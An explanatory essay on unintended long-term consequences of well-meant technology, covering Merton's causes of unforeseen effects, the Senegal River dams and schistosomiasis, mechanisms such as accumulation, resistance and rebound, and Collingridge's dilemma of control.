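# Unintended long-term consequences of well-intended technology, and whether forecasting across disciplines can anticipate them

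## What counts as an unintended long-term consequence

An unintended consequence is an effect that an action was not meant to have, whether or not anyone foresaw it. New technologies have many, because a dam, a drug or a refrigerant affects more than the problem it was meant to solve. Some of these effects are trivial or welcome, but most of the research concerns harms, especially those that take years to appear or that fall on people who had no part in the original problem.

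The idea is much older than the study of technology. Econlib's *Unintended Consequences* gives an example from 1692, when the English philosopher John Locke urged the defeat of a bill to lower the maximum interest rate from 6 to 4 percent. Its supporters wanted to help borrowers, but Locke expected it to hurt them. In 1936 the American sociologist Robert K. Merton published the first full analysis of the subject. He attributed people's failure to foresee such effects to ignorance, error and short-term interest, among other causes.

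### Unintended and unanticipated effects

In 1936 Merton used the word "unanticipated". Most later writers prefer "unintended" and use it as though it meant the same thing, which the social scientist Frank de Zwart criticised in 2015. His Google Scholar search returned about 110,000 results for "unintended consequences" and about 15,100 for "unanticipated consequences". An unanticipated consequence is one that the people who decided on the action did not foresee. All such consequences are unintended, since nobody can aim at a result they do not expect. But people also foresee unwelcome effects and go ahead anyway, and treating the words as synonyms obscures those cases. De Zwart traced the confusion to Merton, who used the two words interchangeably in his later work.

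A painkiller can illustrate all the combinations.

| | Foreseen by those who decided | Not foreseen |
|---|---|---|
| **Intended** | The drug relieves pain | No cases: nobody can aim at an effect they do not expect |
| **Not intended** | The drug makes the patient drowsy, as the doctor knew it might | The drug causes a reaction that nobody had suspected |

Andrews gives the example of a drowsy patient in *Better anticipating unintended consequences*. The doctor does not want the drowsiness but expects it, and so advises the patient not to drive.

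De Zwart called effects that are foreseen but not intended "permitted outcomes". They need a different explanation from surprises, because the people in charge saw the harm coming and went ahead anyway. They may have thought that doing nothing would be worse, or they may have gambled, or not much cared. Better forecasting might have prevented a harm that nobody foresaw, but it would have changed little in any of these cases.

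Real decisions are harder to place in the table than painkillers are. A parasitologist may foresee a harm that the minister who signs the contract does not. Foresight also comes in degrees. An official who hears that a project "may affect health" has some foresight, but much less than one who hears which disease to expect and where.

### An irrigation example

In 1972, after severe drought, Mali, Mauritania and Senegal set up a joint authority, known by its French initials OMVS, to develop the Senegal River. The Diama dam, which dates from 1986, stands near the river's mouth and keeps seawater out of the delta. The Manantali dam, which dates from 1988, is far upstream in Mali and stores rainwater for the dry months. The dams gave farmers water for irrigation. *Impacts of Irrigation Water on the Hydrodynamics and Saline Behavior* (Gning, Orban and colleagues, 2021) puts the irrigated area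 on the Senegalese side at 85,000 hectares, most of it planted with rice.

The water also brought schistosomiasis, or bilharzia, an infection with parasitic worms that spend part of their lives in freshwater snails and enter through the skin when people stand or wash in the water. Untreated, it slowly damages the organs. Before the Diama dam, according to *Urogenital schistosomiasis in three different water access in the Senegal river basin*, nobody had reported the intestinal form in the delta, and the urinary form infected about 10 percent of people in the surveyed villages on higher ground. Two years after the dam, doctors found the intestinal form in the town of Richard-Toll, and a major outbreak followed.

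The mechanism is fairly well understood. The snails that carry the intestinal worm do badly in salty water, as *Land use impacts on parasitic infection* explains, and Diama kept the salt out. WASH (1994), a US-funded health study of the river basin, listed further causes: a steadier water level, more shoreline plants, migrants from places where people already had the disease, and human waste in the water. The dam may also have shut out the river prawns that eat the snails. When researchers restored prawns at one Senegalese village's water point, reinfection there was lower than in a nearby village, according to *Nearly 400 million people are at higher risk of schistosomiasis*.

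The outbreak was a collateral effect, meaning an effect on people, places or systems other than those the measure was aimed at. The planners wanted crops and electricity, but the outbreak harmed the health of people living beside the water.

Salt in the soil is the usual textbook example of a delayed effect, one that becomes visible only long after people adopt the measure. The delta has shallow, very salty groundwater left behind by the sea. Irrigation water seeps down and raises this groundwater. Evaporation then draws the salty water up through the soil and leaves the salt near the surface, where it can build up over the years until crops suffer. One effect can carry several of these labels. If yields fall because of the salt, the effect is also a perverse result, because it worsens the problem the measure was meant to solve.

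The evidence that irrigation has had this perverse result in the Senegal delta is more mixed than the textbook version suggests. Gning and colleagues report that salt is driving farmers off several irrigation schemes. But Wopereis, Ceuppens and colleagues (1998), in *Preserving soil quality under irrigation in the Senegal River Valley*, found nearly the opposite when they measured 158 rice fields. Electrical conductivity, which rises with salt, averaged 0.6 decisiemens per metre in fields with two rice crops a year, 2.5 in undrained fields with one crop, 4.7 on unfarmed land outside the schemes, and 5.7 in abandoned fields. The soils were salty to begin with, and the standing water on a rice field seemed to hold the salt down. Abandoned fields may therefore be salty partly because farmers stopped flooding them. Farmers also gave other reasons for cutting back, such as trouble getting credit.

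Later measurements by Gning and colleagues are consistent with this. At one rice scheme, the groundwater rose by at least a metre after irrigation began, and the salt became more dilute. Within a month of irrigation stopping, both the water level and the salt concentration had returned to their starting values.

Unintended effects can also be good, so counting only the harms of a technology misjudges its overall effect. Aspirin, sold to relieve pain, turned out to help prevent heart attacks. Dams often spread schistosomiasis, but they may also reduce it. *Schistosomiasis and water resources development in Africa* (Sule, El Lahham and colleagues, 2025) reports that the urinary form of the disease declined in Egypt after the Aswan High Dam because the regulated river offered its host snails less habitat, although the intestinal form may have spread.

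### Merton's two problems of method

Merton pointed out two difficulties that arise before unintended effects can be explained. The first is attributing an effect to an action. Strictly speaking, a consequence is only what would not have happened without the action, so every claim about consequences is also a claim about the counterfactual, what would have happened otherwise. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so the best substitute is usually a measurement from before the action together with a comparison group the action did not affect.

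The Senegal outbreak is a strong case by this standard, because researchers had looked for the intestinal disease beforehand and had not found it. Such records are rare. Sule and colleagues found usable figures on how infection changed for only 11 of the about 1,600 medium-sized and large dams operating in African regions with schistosomiasis.

Without good records, sources can disagree even about the direction of an effect. WASH reported that urinary schistosomiasis kept expanding in the Upper and Middle Nile Valleys after the Aswan High Dam, which is hard to reconcile with the decline that Sule and colleagues describe. The two agree much more about the effect of canals. After engineers raised an older dam at Aswan in 1933, farmers could irrigate all year round. WASH reported that infection in two southern provinces rose from under 10 percent before the change to nearly 50 percent three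 years later.

Global totals cannot replace such comparisons. FAO (2024), the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, estimated that salt affects nearly 1.4 billion hectares of land. According to Kaieteur News (2024), the agency also estimated, with considerable uncertainty, that salt affects 10 percent of irrigated cropland and the same share of rain-fed cropland. Irrigation may still be responsible for a great deal of salt in dry regions, but the totals alone cannot show how much.

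Merton's second problem is how to establish what people intended. They may declare afterwards that whatever happened was the plan, like the rider in Merton's example who falls off a horse and claims to have been dismounting. When the outcome is harmful, they are tempted instead to claim that nobody could have foreseen it.

Organisations' intentions are easier to study than individuals', since organisations usually put their aims in writing, but they list many at once. The OMVS wanted irrigation, river transport, industry, water for towns, and electricity for three capital cities outside the river basin. WASH noted that these aims competed for the same water. In *Tracing the inclusion of health as a component of the food-energy-water nexus*, Lund, Harrington and colleagues (2022) studied policy papers, impact assessments and operating documents for the basin from 1996 to 2016. The policies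 treated health as important, but this priority did not carry through to how the operators managed the dams. Whether the authority intended to protect health therefore depends on which documents one relies on as evidence of its aims.

### What good faith requires

To act in good faith, decision-makers must actually be pursuing a worthy aim, not just stating one. They must also not want the harm, and must deal honestly with any evidence of it that reaches them. They can still be wrong, and they can know about the harm in advance. A doctor, for example, can prescribe a drug in good faith while knowing it has side effects.

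Moral philosophers have a stricter test for foreseen harm, the principle of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas. The act must not be wrong in itself, the person must aim only at the good effect, the bad effect must not be the means of achieving it, and there must be a serious enough reason to accept the bad effect. With technology, the last condition is usually the hardest to apply, because the people who weigh the effects often don't bear the harm. The Manantali dam, for example, was meant to supply electricity to the capitals, but the disease spread in the villages.

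Good faith is often disputed because ignorance is a convenient defence. De Zwart's sharpest example, from outside technology, is China's shortage of girls. Scholars commonly describe it as an unintended consequence of the one-child policy, and some assume that the government did not foresee it. Research by the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh indicates that officials did expect the shortage, and that the authorities then forbade scholars to study it. The effect was still unintended, because the officials did not want fewer girls, but the ban on research makes it much harder to call the policy an honest mistake.

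Andrews points out that failing to anticipate harm can look like a moral lapse when the real cause is a lack of competence or the wrong incentives. For example, a contractor paid by a government to deliver a dam has little reason to study how the dam will affect snail populations.

### Forecasts, foresight and assessment

Forecasting is one of several ways to look ahead, each with its own standard of success. A forecast is a statement about a future outcome, usually with a probability, that is definite enough to score later. "There is a 70 percent chance that intestinal schistosomiasis will reach Richard-Toll by 1990" would have been a forecast, whereas "Water projects can affect health" is true but too vague to score.

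A conditional forecast states what will happen if somebody takes a particular action in a particular way. Locke's argument about interest rates was one. As Econlib summarises it, he expected people to find ways around the new limit, borrowers to bear the cost, and credit to become scarcer wherever people obeyed the law. Decision-makers need forecasts of this kind, preferably in pairs. For Diama, one forecast might have assumed a steady water level and the other a level that rose and fell sharply, which can reduce transmission.

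Only one of the possible outcomes can be observed. If officials heed a warning and the harm does not occur, the forecaster will look wrong but may have been right. A false alarm is a warning of harm that would not have occurred even without precautions. Distinguishing a successful warning from a false alarm again requires estimating what would have happened otherwise.

Foresight is the structured study of several possible futures without choosing the most likely one. Andrews recommends it when the future is too uncertain to predict, so that people can think through how they would manage each outcome. People can't score foresight as they would a forecast, so they have to judge it by whether it improves preparation.

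Technology assessment is the study of a technology's wider and later effects to inform a decision, and it may draw on both forecasts and foresight. Official impact assessments of dams are a similar kind of study. Such studies can miss harms that specialists know well. Researchers have recognised the link between dams and schistosomiasis since the early twentieth century, yet De Leo (2023) reported that 12 of 18 official dam assessments did not mention the disease. Leaving it out may be reasonable where the parasite is absent, but elsewhere the omission suggests that existing knowledge did not reach the assessors. Predicting the Senegal outbreak required some knowledge of hydrology, snail biology and where migrant workers would come from. Interdisciplinary work combines such knowledge in a single analysis rather than a collection of separate reports.

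On the Senegal River, different people had some of that knowledge at different times. In 1974 a health study for Mauritania's planning ministry predicted malaria and bilharzia at Foum Gleita, an irrigation scheme on a tributary, and the planners changed the design partly to avoid them. In 1978 the OMVS and the US aid agency assessed the whole programme and expected no serious problems. Two later reports, in 1980 and 1984, predicted serious problems with bilharzia and Rift Valley fever, a virus spread by mosquitoes. The reservoirs began to fill around 1986. A year later Rift Valley fever broke out near the new dams, including at Foum Gleita, and killed about 200 people in Mauritania.

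WASH knew of only one earlier human epidemic of that fever, at Aswan in 1977. The 1978 team could have learned from it, but the 1974 team worked too early to do so. The warning was clear by 1984, only two years before the water was due. A late warning may come after lock-in, when a technology has become too costly or too embedded to change. The evidence therefore has to show which harms were foreseeable, who could have foreseen them, and whether they could have done so early enough to matter.

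## How collateral and delayed effects arise

Whether anyone could have foreseen a harm, and how early, depends a good deal on how it arises. The seven mechanisms below occur in very different technologies, and several can operate in one case. Some are simple enough to write as a formula, so we can calculate how much warning people would get.

### Accumulation

A substance builds up when people release it faster than it breaks down or washes away. The simplest model works like a bathtub with a running tap and an open drain:

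dS/dt = E − S/τ

S is the stock (the amount of the substance present), E is the amount people add each year, and τ is the average number of years the substance lasts. Annual losses, S/τ, grow with the stock, so the stock rises until losses equal additions, which happens when S = E × τ.

Suppose a factory releases 1 tonne a year of a substance that lasts 100 years on average. Starting from zero, the stock after t years is 100 × (1 − e^(−t/100)) tonnes, or about 26 tonnes after 30 years. If the factory then halves its emissions, the stock keeps rising towards 50 tonnes, because 0.5 tonnes a year is still coming in and only 0.26 tonnes a year is disappearing. To hold the stock at 26 tonnes, the factory would have to cut its emissions by 74 percent instead of half. Laboratory experiments have found that many people expect the stock to fall when emissions are halved.

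Suppose that harm begins at 20 tonnes. The stock takes about 22 years to reach that level, and until then health records would contain no sign of harm. If the factory closes in year 30, the stock takes another 26 years to drop back below 20 tonnes. If the substance lasted only one year, the stock would level off at 1 tonne within a few years and would fall almost as quickly after a cut in emissions. Persistence is therefore one of the most useful things to know about a new chemical, and chemists can at least estimate it before the product goes on sale.

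Phosphate fertiliser, for example, is made from rock that usually contains traces of cadmium, a toxic metal. Each application adds very little, but cadmium leaves topsoil slowly, so it builds up with repeated use. Crops take up some of it, and it also accumulates in the people who eat them because it stays in the kidneys for decades. A single value of τ is a simplification here, since acid soils lose cadmium faster than others.

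### Selection for resistance

Drugs, pesticides and herbicides kill susceptible organisms and leave resistant ones to reproduce. A few individuals may carry a resistant variant before anyone uses the product. If they leave twice as many descendants as the others, the odds of resistance (resistant individuals divided by susceptible ones) double each generation:

odds after n generations = starting odds × 2ⁿ

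If a variant starts at one in a million and its odds double each generation, it makes up about 0.1 percent of the population after 10 generations, about half after 20, and nearly 90 percent after 23. Because the variant stays rare for most of this time, the product seems to work perfectly until the last few generations.

A survey could detect the change earlier, but only if it tests enough samples for resistance. In a sample of 1,000 plants, the chance of finding at least one resistant plant is about 3 percent in the fifth generation and 64 percent in the tenth. For a weed with one generation a year, detection in the tenth generation leaves a decade to react before half the plants are resistant, but for bacteria the same number of generations may take only hours.

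The factor of two depends on how heavily people use the product and on what else they use. If resistant individuals leave only 1.2 times as many descendants, the variant takes about 76 generations, instead of 20, to reach half the population.

In 1996 American farmers began planting soybeans engineered to survive the herbicide glyphosate, so that they could spray whole fields and kill only the weeds. By 2000 resistant horseweed had appeared in Delaware, in fields where farmers had relied on glyphosate alone for about three years. The wind carries horseweed seed a long way, so a farmer who had used the herbicide sparingly could get resistant weeds from a neighbour's fields.

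### Changed behaviour

People adjust to a new technology, and the adjustment can cancel part of its benefit. Economists have studied this most closely for energy efficiency, where they call it the rebound effect:

net saving = expected saving × (1 − R)

R is the rebound, the share of expected energy savings that is lost. If a more efficient car is expected to save 100 litres of fuel a year and R is 30 percent, it saves 70. If R is above 100 percent, the efficiency gain increases energy use, which economists call backfire.

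Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues (2021), in *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects*, use cars to explain why efficiency improvements can save less energy than expected. An efficient car makes each kilometre cheaper, so its owner drives more (direct rebound). The owner also spends some of the money saved on other things that take energy to make and use (indirect rebound). If enough people buy such cars, demand for petrol falls and lowers its price, which encourages others to burn more (macroeconomic rebound).

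Estimates of R tend to rise as researchers count more of these effects. The estimate from ACEEE, an American group that promotes energy efficiency, is at the low end and covers only direct rebound. *The rebound effect in road transport*, an OECD paper, pooled 76 studies of driving. *How to Explain the Huge Differences in Rebound Estimates*, by Schütt, Jacksohn and colleagues (2025), pooled 43 studies of households and included indirect effects. Brockway and colleagues reviewed 33 studies of whole economies. *Industrial Energy and Resource Efficiency Rebound Effects* (2026), a review for DESNZ, the British energy department, covers factories. *Reconsidering the Rebound Effect* gives an upper limit for all the effects together.

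| What the estimate covers | Source | Rebound |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | ACEEE | Generally 10 percent or less |
| Direct effect, road transport | *The rebound effect in road transport* | About 12 percent in the short run, 32 percent in the long run |
| Households, direct and indirect | Schütt and colleagues | 41–52 percent on average |
| Whole economy, 21 equilibrium models | Brockway and colleagues | 58 percent on average |
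| Whole economy, 12 studies using other methods | Brockway and colleagues | 71 percent on average |
| Industrial energy efficiency, 17 studies | DESNZ | From 1 percent to over 200 percent, depending on method |
| All effects together | *Reconsidering the Rebound Effect* | About 60 percent as a plausible upper limit |

Part of the dispute is about evidence from fuel prices. Many researchers use how much more people drive when petrol gets cheaper to estimate how much more they would drive in an efficient car. ACEEE objects that people respond differently to efficiency than to price, and that the higher estimates come mainly from price studies. Some studies have found that drivers respond less to efficiency than to price, while others have found that they respond equally or more.

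The larger dispute is about rebound across whole economies. Researchers usually estimate it by running a model with and without the efficiency improvement, so the result depends on their assumptions, especially about how easily firms can use more energy in place of labour or machines. In Brockway and colleagues' review, the same 5 percent improvement in all industries gave a rebound of about 30 percent in one model of the United Kingdom and over 130 percent in a model of Scotland, mainly because Scotland exports a lot of electricity. Most of the models also treat the improvement as free, which probably overstates the rebound, because paying for it would leave people less to spend on other things. But the models also leave out technologies that save labour or materials along with energy, and those could have a larger rebound.

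Three of the 12 studies that used other methods found backfire, meaning a rebound above 100 percent, but *Reconsidering the Rebound Effect* finds no reliable evidence that it happens. The safest reading is that direct rebound is real and usually modest. A total rebound of around 50 percent is plausible, but that estimate relies heavily on models. Assuming zero rebound is much harder to defend, yet Brockway and colleagues found almost no mention of rebound in the documentation of four models behind the international climate panel's energy scenarios. In 9 of the 15 scenarios for which they had figures, the energy used per unit of economic output falls by more than 2.4 percent a year in the 2020s, at least twice the average rate since 1971. If the rebound is large, these forecasts of energy demand are too low because of an effect that economists already knew about.

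Rebound can be welcome, as when poor households heat their homes properly for the first time. Its size also depends heavily on what one measures. In one model of household efficiency, rebound cancelled about 40 percent of the expected energy savings. Energy use still fell, but carbon emissions rose. The country's electricity was already low in carbon, so saving it avoided few emissions, and households caused more than that by spending the money they saved.

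### Substitution of one hazard for another

In their 1995 book *Risk versus Risk*, the policy scholars John Graham and Jonathan Wiener argued that regulators should count the new risks that a safety measure creates as well as the "target risk" it reduces. They called the new ones countervailing risks:

net reduction in risk = reduction in target risk − increase in countervailing risks

Graham and Wiener sorted countervailing risks by the kind of harm and who bears it. In a risk offset, people exchange one harm for another of the same kind. In risk substitution, the same people face a different kind of harm. In a risk transfer, the same kind of harm falls on other people, as when a flood wall sends water into the next town. In risk transformation, both the kind of harm and the people affected change.

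Bisphenol A, or BPA, is a standard example of an offset. Manufacturers used it in hard plastics, the linings of food cans and the paper of till receipts. BPA can imitate the hormone oestrogen, and as concern about this grew, many firms replaced it with bisphenol S or bisphenol F. These substitutes work because their molecules are so similar to BPA's, which means they may also share its hazard. In laboratory tests, they had hormonal effects of broadly similar strength. The European Union restricted BPA in receipts from 2020, and in 2023 its chemicals agency added bisphenol S to the list of substances of very high concern.

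Experts still disagree about how much harm any of these chemicals does at everyday doses. In 2023 the EU's food safety authority cut its safe daily intake for BPA by a factor of 20,000, while Germany's risk assessment institute proposed a limit 1,000 times higher than the new European one. So it isn't clear whether the switch left anyone worse off, but it was a poor way to get rid of this kind of risk.

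A replacement chemical can easily look safer than the one it replaces because it has usually been studied less, so fewer of its harms are known. One remedy is to treat similar chemicals as a group. The EU's ban on BPA in food packaging, adopted in December 2024, also covers other bisphenols that the EU classes as hazardous.

The legal scholars Samuel Rascoff and Richard Revesz argued in 2002 that people who use Graham and Wiener's approach look much harder for the hidden harms of regulation than for its hidden benefits. A rule against one pollutant often reduces others too, and a fair calculation would include those reductions.

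### Loss of a hidden benefit

Some harmful or neglected things have benefits that nobody has recorded, and removing them for a good reason also removes those benefits. The net gain is the harm avoided minus the benefit lost, but planners who don't know about the benefit in effect count it as zero. For example, seawater in the Senegal delta kept the snails in check until the Diama dam shut it out.

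From the 1950s to the 1970s, fishery agencies in the American Pacific Northwest cleared fallen trees and log jams from streams to help salmon swim upstream. Biologists later found that the logs had created the pools where young salmon shelter and had trapped the gravel in which adults spawn. Agencies now pay to put logs back. Similar effects occurred on a much larger scale when India lost the vultures that had disposed of its dead cattle, and when ships switched to cleaner fuel, which removed pollution that had reflected sunlight.

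Collecting more records of the harm a thing does won't show what good it does, but a trial removal might. If the agencies had first cleared a few streams and compared their salmon with those in uncleared streams, they might have found the problem before clearing so many. Asking someone from another field would also have helped, because different specialists studied whether fish could get past and where young fish lived.

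### Feedback

In a feedback loop, an effect in turn changes its cause. Jay Forrester, an engineer who taught management at MIT, built computer models of such loops in companies, cities, and eventually the whole world. His leading example in *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems* (1971) is cheap housing in poor parts of American cities.

Forrester argued that people move until most places are about equally attractive. In his model, if a city builds low-cost housing, more poor people move in. More people then compete for each job, and the new buildings take up land that employers could have used. Incomes fall until the area is no more attractive than anywhere else. Officials then see more poverty and build more housing. Forrester therefore recommended reducing the amount of old, cheap housing and giving the land to businesses.

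Forrester also concluded, more generally, that most policies barely change a social system, because people treat the symptoms instead of the cause. He thought that a small push has a large effect at a few points, but that people tend to push the wrong way. He claimed that policies that improve things for five to ten years usually make them worse after that. If that last claim were generally true, delayed harm would be the normal result of well-meant policy.

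In one run of his world model, Forrester cut the use of natural resources by 75 percent after 1970, which prevented a shortage. Industry and population then kept growing until pollution caused a collapse, and the simulated world population fell to a sixth of its peak within 20 years.

The main criticism is that Forrester assumed most of these relationships instead of measuring them. In an interview with Oltmans (1974) for *On Growth*, the economist William Nordhaus pointed out that population in the model grows faster as people get richer, whereas nearly every study of real countries had found the opposite. He corrected this in a simplified version of the model and got rising prosperity instead of collapse. The model also had no new inventions and no prices, so people went on using up a scarce resource without paying more for it or looking for a substitute. Allen (1975) concluded more generally,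 in *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World*, that Forrester and a colleague had overstated how appropriate their model was.

The city model has had little testing. Bartelet's *Slum dynamics* found only two papers that evaluated it in any way in the first 35 years of the field's own journal. Some outside evidence points against the housing argument. *Who Wants Affordable Housing in their Backyard?* (Diamond and McQuade, 2016) studied American housing built with a tax credit for low-income developments. In poor neighbourhoods, this housing raised nearby house prices by 6.5 percent and reduced crime, while in richer ones it lowered prices by 2.5 percent. The study covered neighbourhoods and Forrester described a whole city over decades, so both could be right. But his model assumes the downward spiral, so better evidence is needed to show that it happens.

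Forrester's idea is still useful for spotting possible problems. A planner can ask who will move, buy or build differently once a measure works, and whether those changes will undo its benefit. The planner needs data to predict how large that effect will be or when it will come.

### Tight coupling

The sociologist Charles Perrow studied sudden harm. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he argued that serious accidents are "normal" in some technologies, meaning that nobody can prevent them all. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes the two conditions that lead to such accidents. In a system with interactive complexity, parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't quickly understand. In a tightly coupled system, a change in one part rapidly affects others, which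 leaves little time to step in.

Complex systems are hard to check because the number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of parts. Ten parts form 45 pairs that might interact, and 100 parts form 4,950, not counting combinations of three or more. Backups help less when a single event can disable them all. If two safety devices fail independently, each once in 100 uses, both fail together once in 10,000 uses. But if an event such as a fire disables both once in 1,000 uses, that event causes most of the double failures.

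Extra safety equipment can also cause an accident. In 1966, at the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added as a safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow concluded that safety measures add complexity and so make accidents more likely, and that people should not build such systems if an accident would be catastrophic.

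Dulac and colleagues accept the point about backups but reject the conclusion, because backups are the only engineering remedy Perrow considers. Engineers can also use a less dangerous material, remove unnecessary parts or separate one part from another. Air traffic control does the last of these by dividing the sky into sectors, limiting the contact between them and keeping aircraft far enough apart that a controller has time to correct a mistake. Other researchers had cited it as evidence against Perrow because it is complex but has few accidents. Dulac and colleagues reply that it is safe because its designers made it loosely coupled, which supports Perrow's account of the causes but undermines his pessimism.

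Hopkins goes further in *The limits of normal accident theory*, arguing that the theory applies to very few accidents and that its terms are too vague to identify which ones. This is a serious problem for forecasting, because the theory predicts nothing if analysts can decide only after an accident that a system was tightly coupled.

Dulac and colleagues also point out that people can prepare for a harm without foreseeing its cause. This applies well beyond reactors. A shipbuilder, for example, can fit lifeboats without knowing every way a ship could sink.

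### Delay, displacement and early signs

These mechanisms differ in how long they hide a harm, where the harm ends up and what an observer could measure in the meantime.

| Mechanism | Delay | Displacement | What to monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulation | Long before the harm, and long again after people act | To wherever the substance travels | The amount in soil, water or body tissue |
| Resistance | Many quiet generations, then rapid failure | To neighbours and later users | The share of resistant organisms in routine samples |
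| Changed behaviour | Usually short for direct rebound, longer for the rest | To other products, industries and countries | Total energy use as well as efficiency |
| Substitution | Depends on the replacement | Sometimes to other people | Sales of the replacement, and tests of similar chemicals |
| Loss of a hidden benefit | Short or long, depending on how fast the benefit fades | To anyone who relied on it unknowingly | Places with and without a trial removal |
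| Feedback | Often years | To other parts of the system | Migration, prices and building |
| Tight coupling | None once the failure starts | To workers and bystanders | Near misses, though some accidents give no warning |

Accumulation and resistance give the best chance of an early warning if people monitor the cause as well as the harm, because the cause grows steadily before the harm appears. In the factory example, yearly measurements would show the stock rising from the start, while doctors would see no harm for 22 years.

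Perrow's theory does not help with slow harms like these. A *Book Review* of *Normal Accidents* points out that the theory leaves out the widespread pollution from burning fossil fuels, which comes from equipment working as designed. Even a carefully kept near-miss log at a power station would not record this pollution.

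## Why delayed effects are hard to foresee, and when a forecast is worth its cost

Monitoring can reveal a growing stock or spreading resistance only if somebody thinks to measure it. In a 1936 paper, Merton tried to explain why people so often fail to look for such effects, or look and still misjudge them. He named five causes: ignorance, error, the "imperious immediacy of interest", basic values, and predictions that change what they predict.

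### Merton's five causes

Ignorance is the obvious reason people fail to foresee delayed effects, but Merton thought other writers relied on it too much. After a disaster, people tend to argue that they would have foreseen it if they had known enough. This is a tautology, because "enough" here just means "enough to foresee it", and an argument that fits every surprise can't explain any of them. To make a testable claim, one has to name the missing fact and say who could have found it, when, and at what cost. On the Senegal River, one such fact was the Aswan epidemic of Rift Valley fever, which the 1978 assessors could have found.

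Merton pointed out that gathering information takes time and energy that people need for other purposes. Some ignorance is therefore sensible, and the amount depends on how valuable a forecast would be.

Merton used "error" to mean misjudging a situation that one could have judged correctly. He thought the most common error was to assume that whatever worked before will keep working. For example, a farmer whose herbicide has killed every weed for years may not expect weeds to become resistant.

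Merton's "imperious immediacy of interest" means wanting the immediate result so much that one doesn't consider what else will follow. A government that has just been through a drought, for example, may think about little besides water. Basic values can have a similar effect, because people who think an act is their duty may not consider its results. Merton took his example from the sociologist Max Weber. Ascetic Protestants worked hard and avoided luxury because they believed God required it, and the wealth they built up as a result undermined their asceticism.

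Merton's last cause applies only to human affairs, because it depends on people acting differently when they hear a forecast about themselves. Merton thought that Karl Marx's prediction of growing misery among workers had encouraged them to organise, which helped to prevent the misery. Similarly, on a smaller scale, the planners at Foum Gleita changed their design in response to the 1974 warning about disease.

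More research can reduce ignorance and some errors. It does little when interest or values make people want a result so much that they don't read the research. Those cases need a different remedy, such as giving the study to somebody with no stake in the project. A self-defeating forecast needs no remedy if the aim is to prevent harm.

Sociologists have repeated this list for decades without testing it much. *The “Merton Classification” in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected* (Mica, 2015) found that later writers had accepted it, extended it, absorbed it into other theories, changed its subject or dropped it, mostly without referring to one another's refinements. The list works better as a checklist than as a theory because it doesn't show how often each cause operates.

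Even careful and disinterested people would struggle to foresee some delayed effects, because in some systems tiny differences at the start grow into large ones. Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* gives this as one reason to doubt that anyone can predict the far future. If the error in a forecast doubles every year, measuring today's conditions a thousand times more precisely adds only about ten years of useful forecasting, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024.

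In the bathtub model of a persistent pollutant, however, a mistake about the starting stock shrinks over time because the original stock gradually drains away. A chemist may therefore predict the amount of cadmium in a field decades ahead more reliably than an economist can predict the price of the wheat grown there.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, thought the main problem was timing. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he argued that people can easily change a technology when it is new, but don't yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they do know, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Many effects appear only once a technology is in wide use, and by then other technologies, jobs and habits depend on it. Collingridge called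 this dependence entrenchment, which is close to what later writers call lock-in.

Collingridge didn't expect better forecasting to solve the problem. He thought that people deciding about a new technology usually know too little to assign probabilities to its effects, so they should choose technologies whose mistakes they can correct, a property he called corrigibility. A related idea is control cost, the cost of applying a remedy once a decision turns out to be wrong. If nobody knows the control cost in advance, he preferred options with low fixed costs, since abandoning them wastes less money. He also advised keeping several technologies in use, so that society doesn't depend on any one of them.

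Collingridge's warning signs of an inflexible technology are long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, the American space shuttle, system-built tower blocks and large irrigation schemes in developing countries. Avoiding these features can cost more, because large units are often cheaper to run when nothing goes wrong.

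He also described a "hedging circle", in which forecasts can cause entrenchment. Planners fear a power shortage, so they forecast electricity demand generously and build for it. Consumers respond to the plentiful supply by using more, which makes the forecast look right and justifies more building. Unlike the prediction in Merton's example, which defeated itself, this one fulfils itself, so checking it against later demand would not reveal the problem.

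*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, compares the dilemma with about forty years of experience and finds that it is often less severe than its strict form, which would make it impossible to control any technology in time. The first half of the dilemma assumes that a new technology's harms must also be unfamiliar. But a new kind of engine still burns fuel and emits pollutants that chemists understand, and regulators already have ways to limit them. Most of the successes the article describes involve familiar harms like these.

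In other cases people knew less but had more control. Nobody can list every way an airliner or reactor might fail, but a small number of competent organisations run them, and almost everyone accepts the need for strict safety rules. Public agencies also had strong control over some frightening laboratory research, such as early genetic engineering, because they paid for much of it and could halt it.

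The hardest cases involved a newly discovered way of causing harm, often by a substance that people already used widely and thought safe, as with smog from car exhausts and the build-up of pesticides in wildlife. According to the article, a new mechanism of harm predicts trouble better than a new technology does. Control was also difficult when the harm depended mainly on how people used something, as with smartphones, or when one name covered many different activities, as with "nanotechnology".

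These categories are useful, but the article illustrates them with selected cases instead of counting successes and failures in a sample. It also says that a few decades without catastrophe may be too short to prove that a rare risk is under control. In many of the successes, regulators acted only after millions of polluting cars were on the road, which was good enough only because much of the damage was reversible.

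Collingridge's remedy has gaps too. Genus and Stirling note that he wanted the people a technology affects to have a say, but didn't explain how to identify them or give them real influence. It can also be easier to withdraw a device than to reverse its effects. A factory that is cheap to close is not corrigible in any useful sense if its pollution lasts a century.

### Whether anyone can know the total effect

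Some philosophers think the problem is much more fundamental than timing. In 2000 James Lenman argued that we have almost no idea whether any action does more good than harm in the long run. In his example, a bandit in ancient Germany spares a pregnant woman who is a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Even small acts can change who exists. Stopping to help somebody cross the road delays other people by a few seconds, and one of them may then conceive a different child that evening. Everything that child and its descendants do follows partly from the delay.

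Greaves argues in *Cluelessness* that these effects neither fade over time nor cancel out. They persist because the number of people whose existence depends on the act tends to grow with each generation. Their total also tends to get larger as the number of effects increases. If an act has n independent effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of good, the average size of the total is about 0.8 × √n. With 10,000 effects, that is about 80 units, far more than the good of one helpful act.

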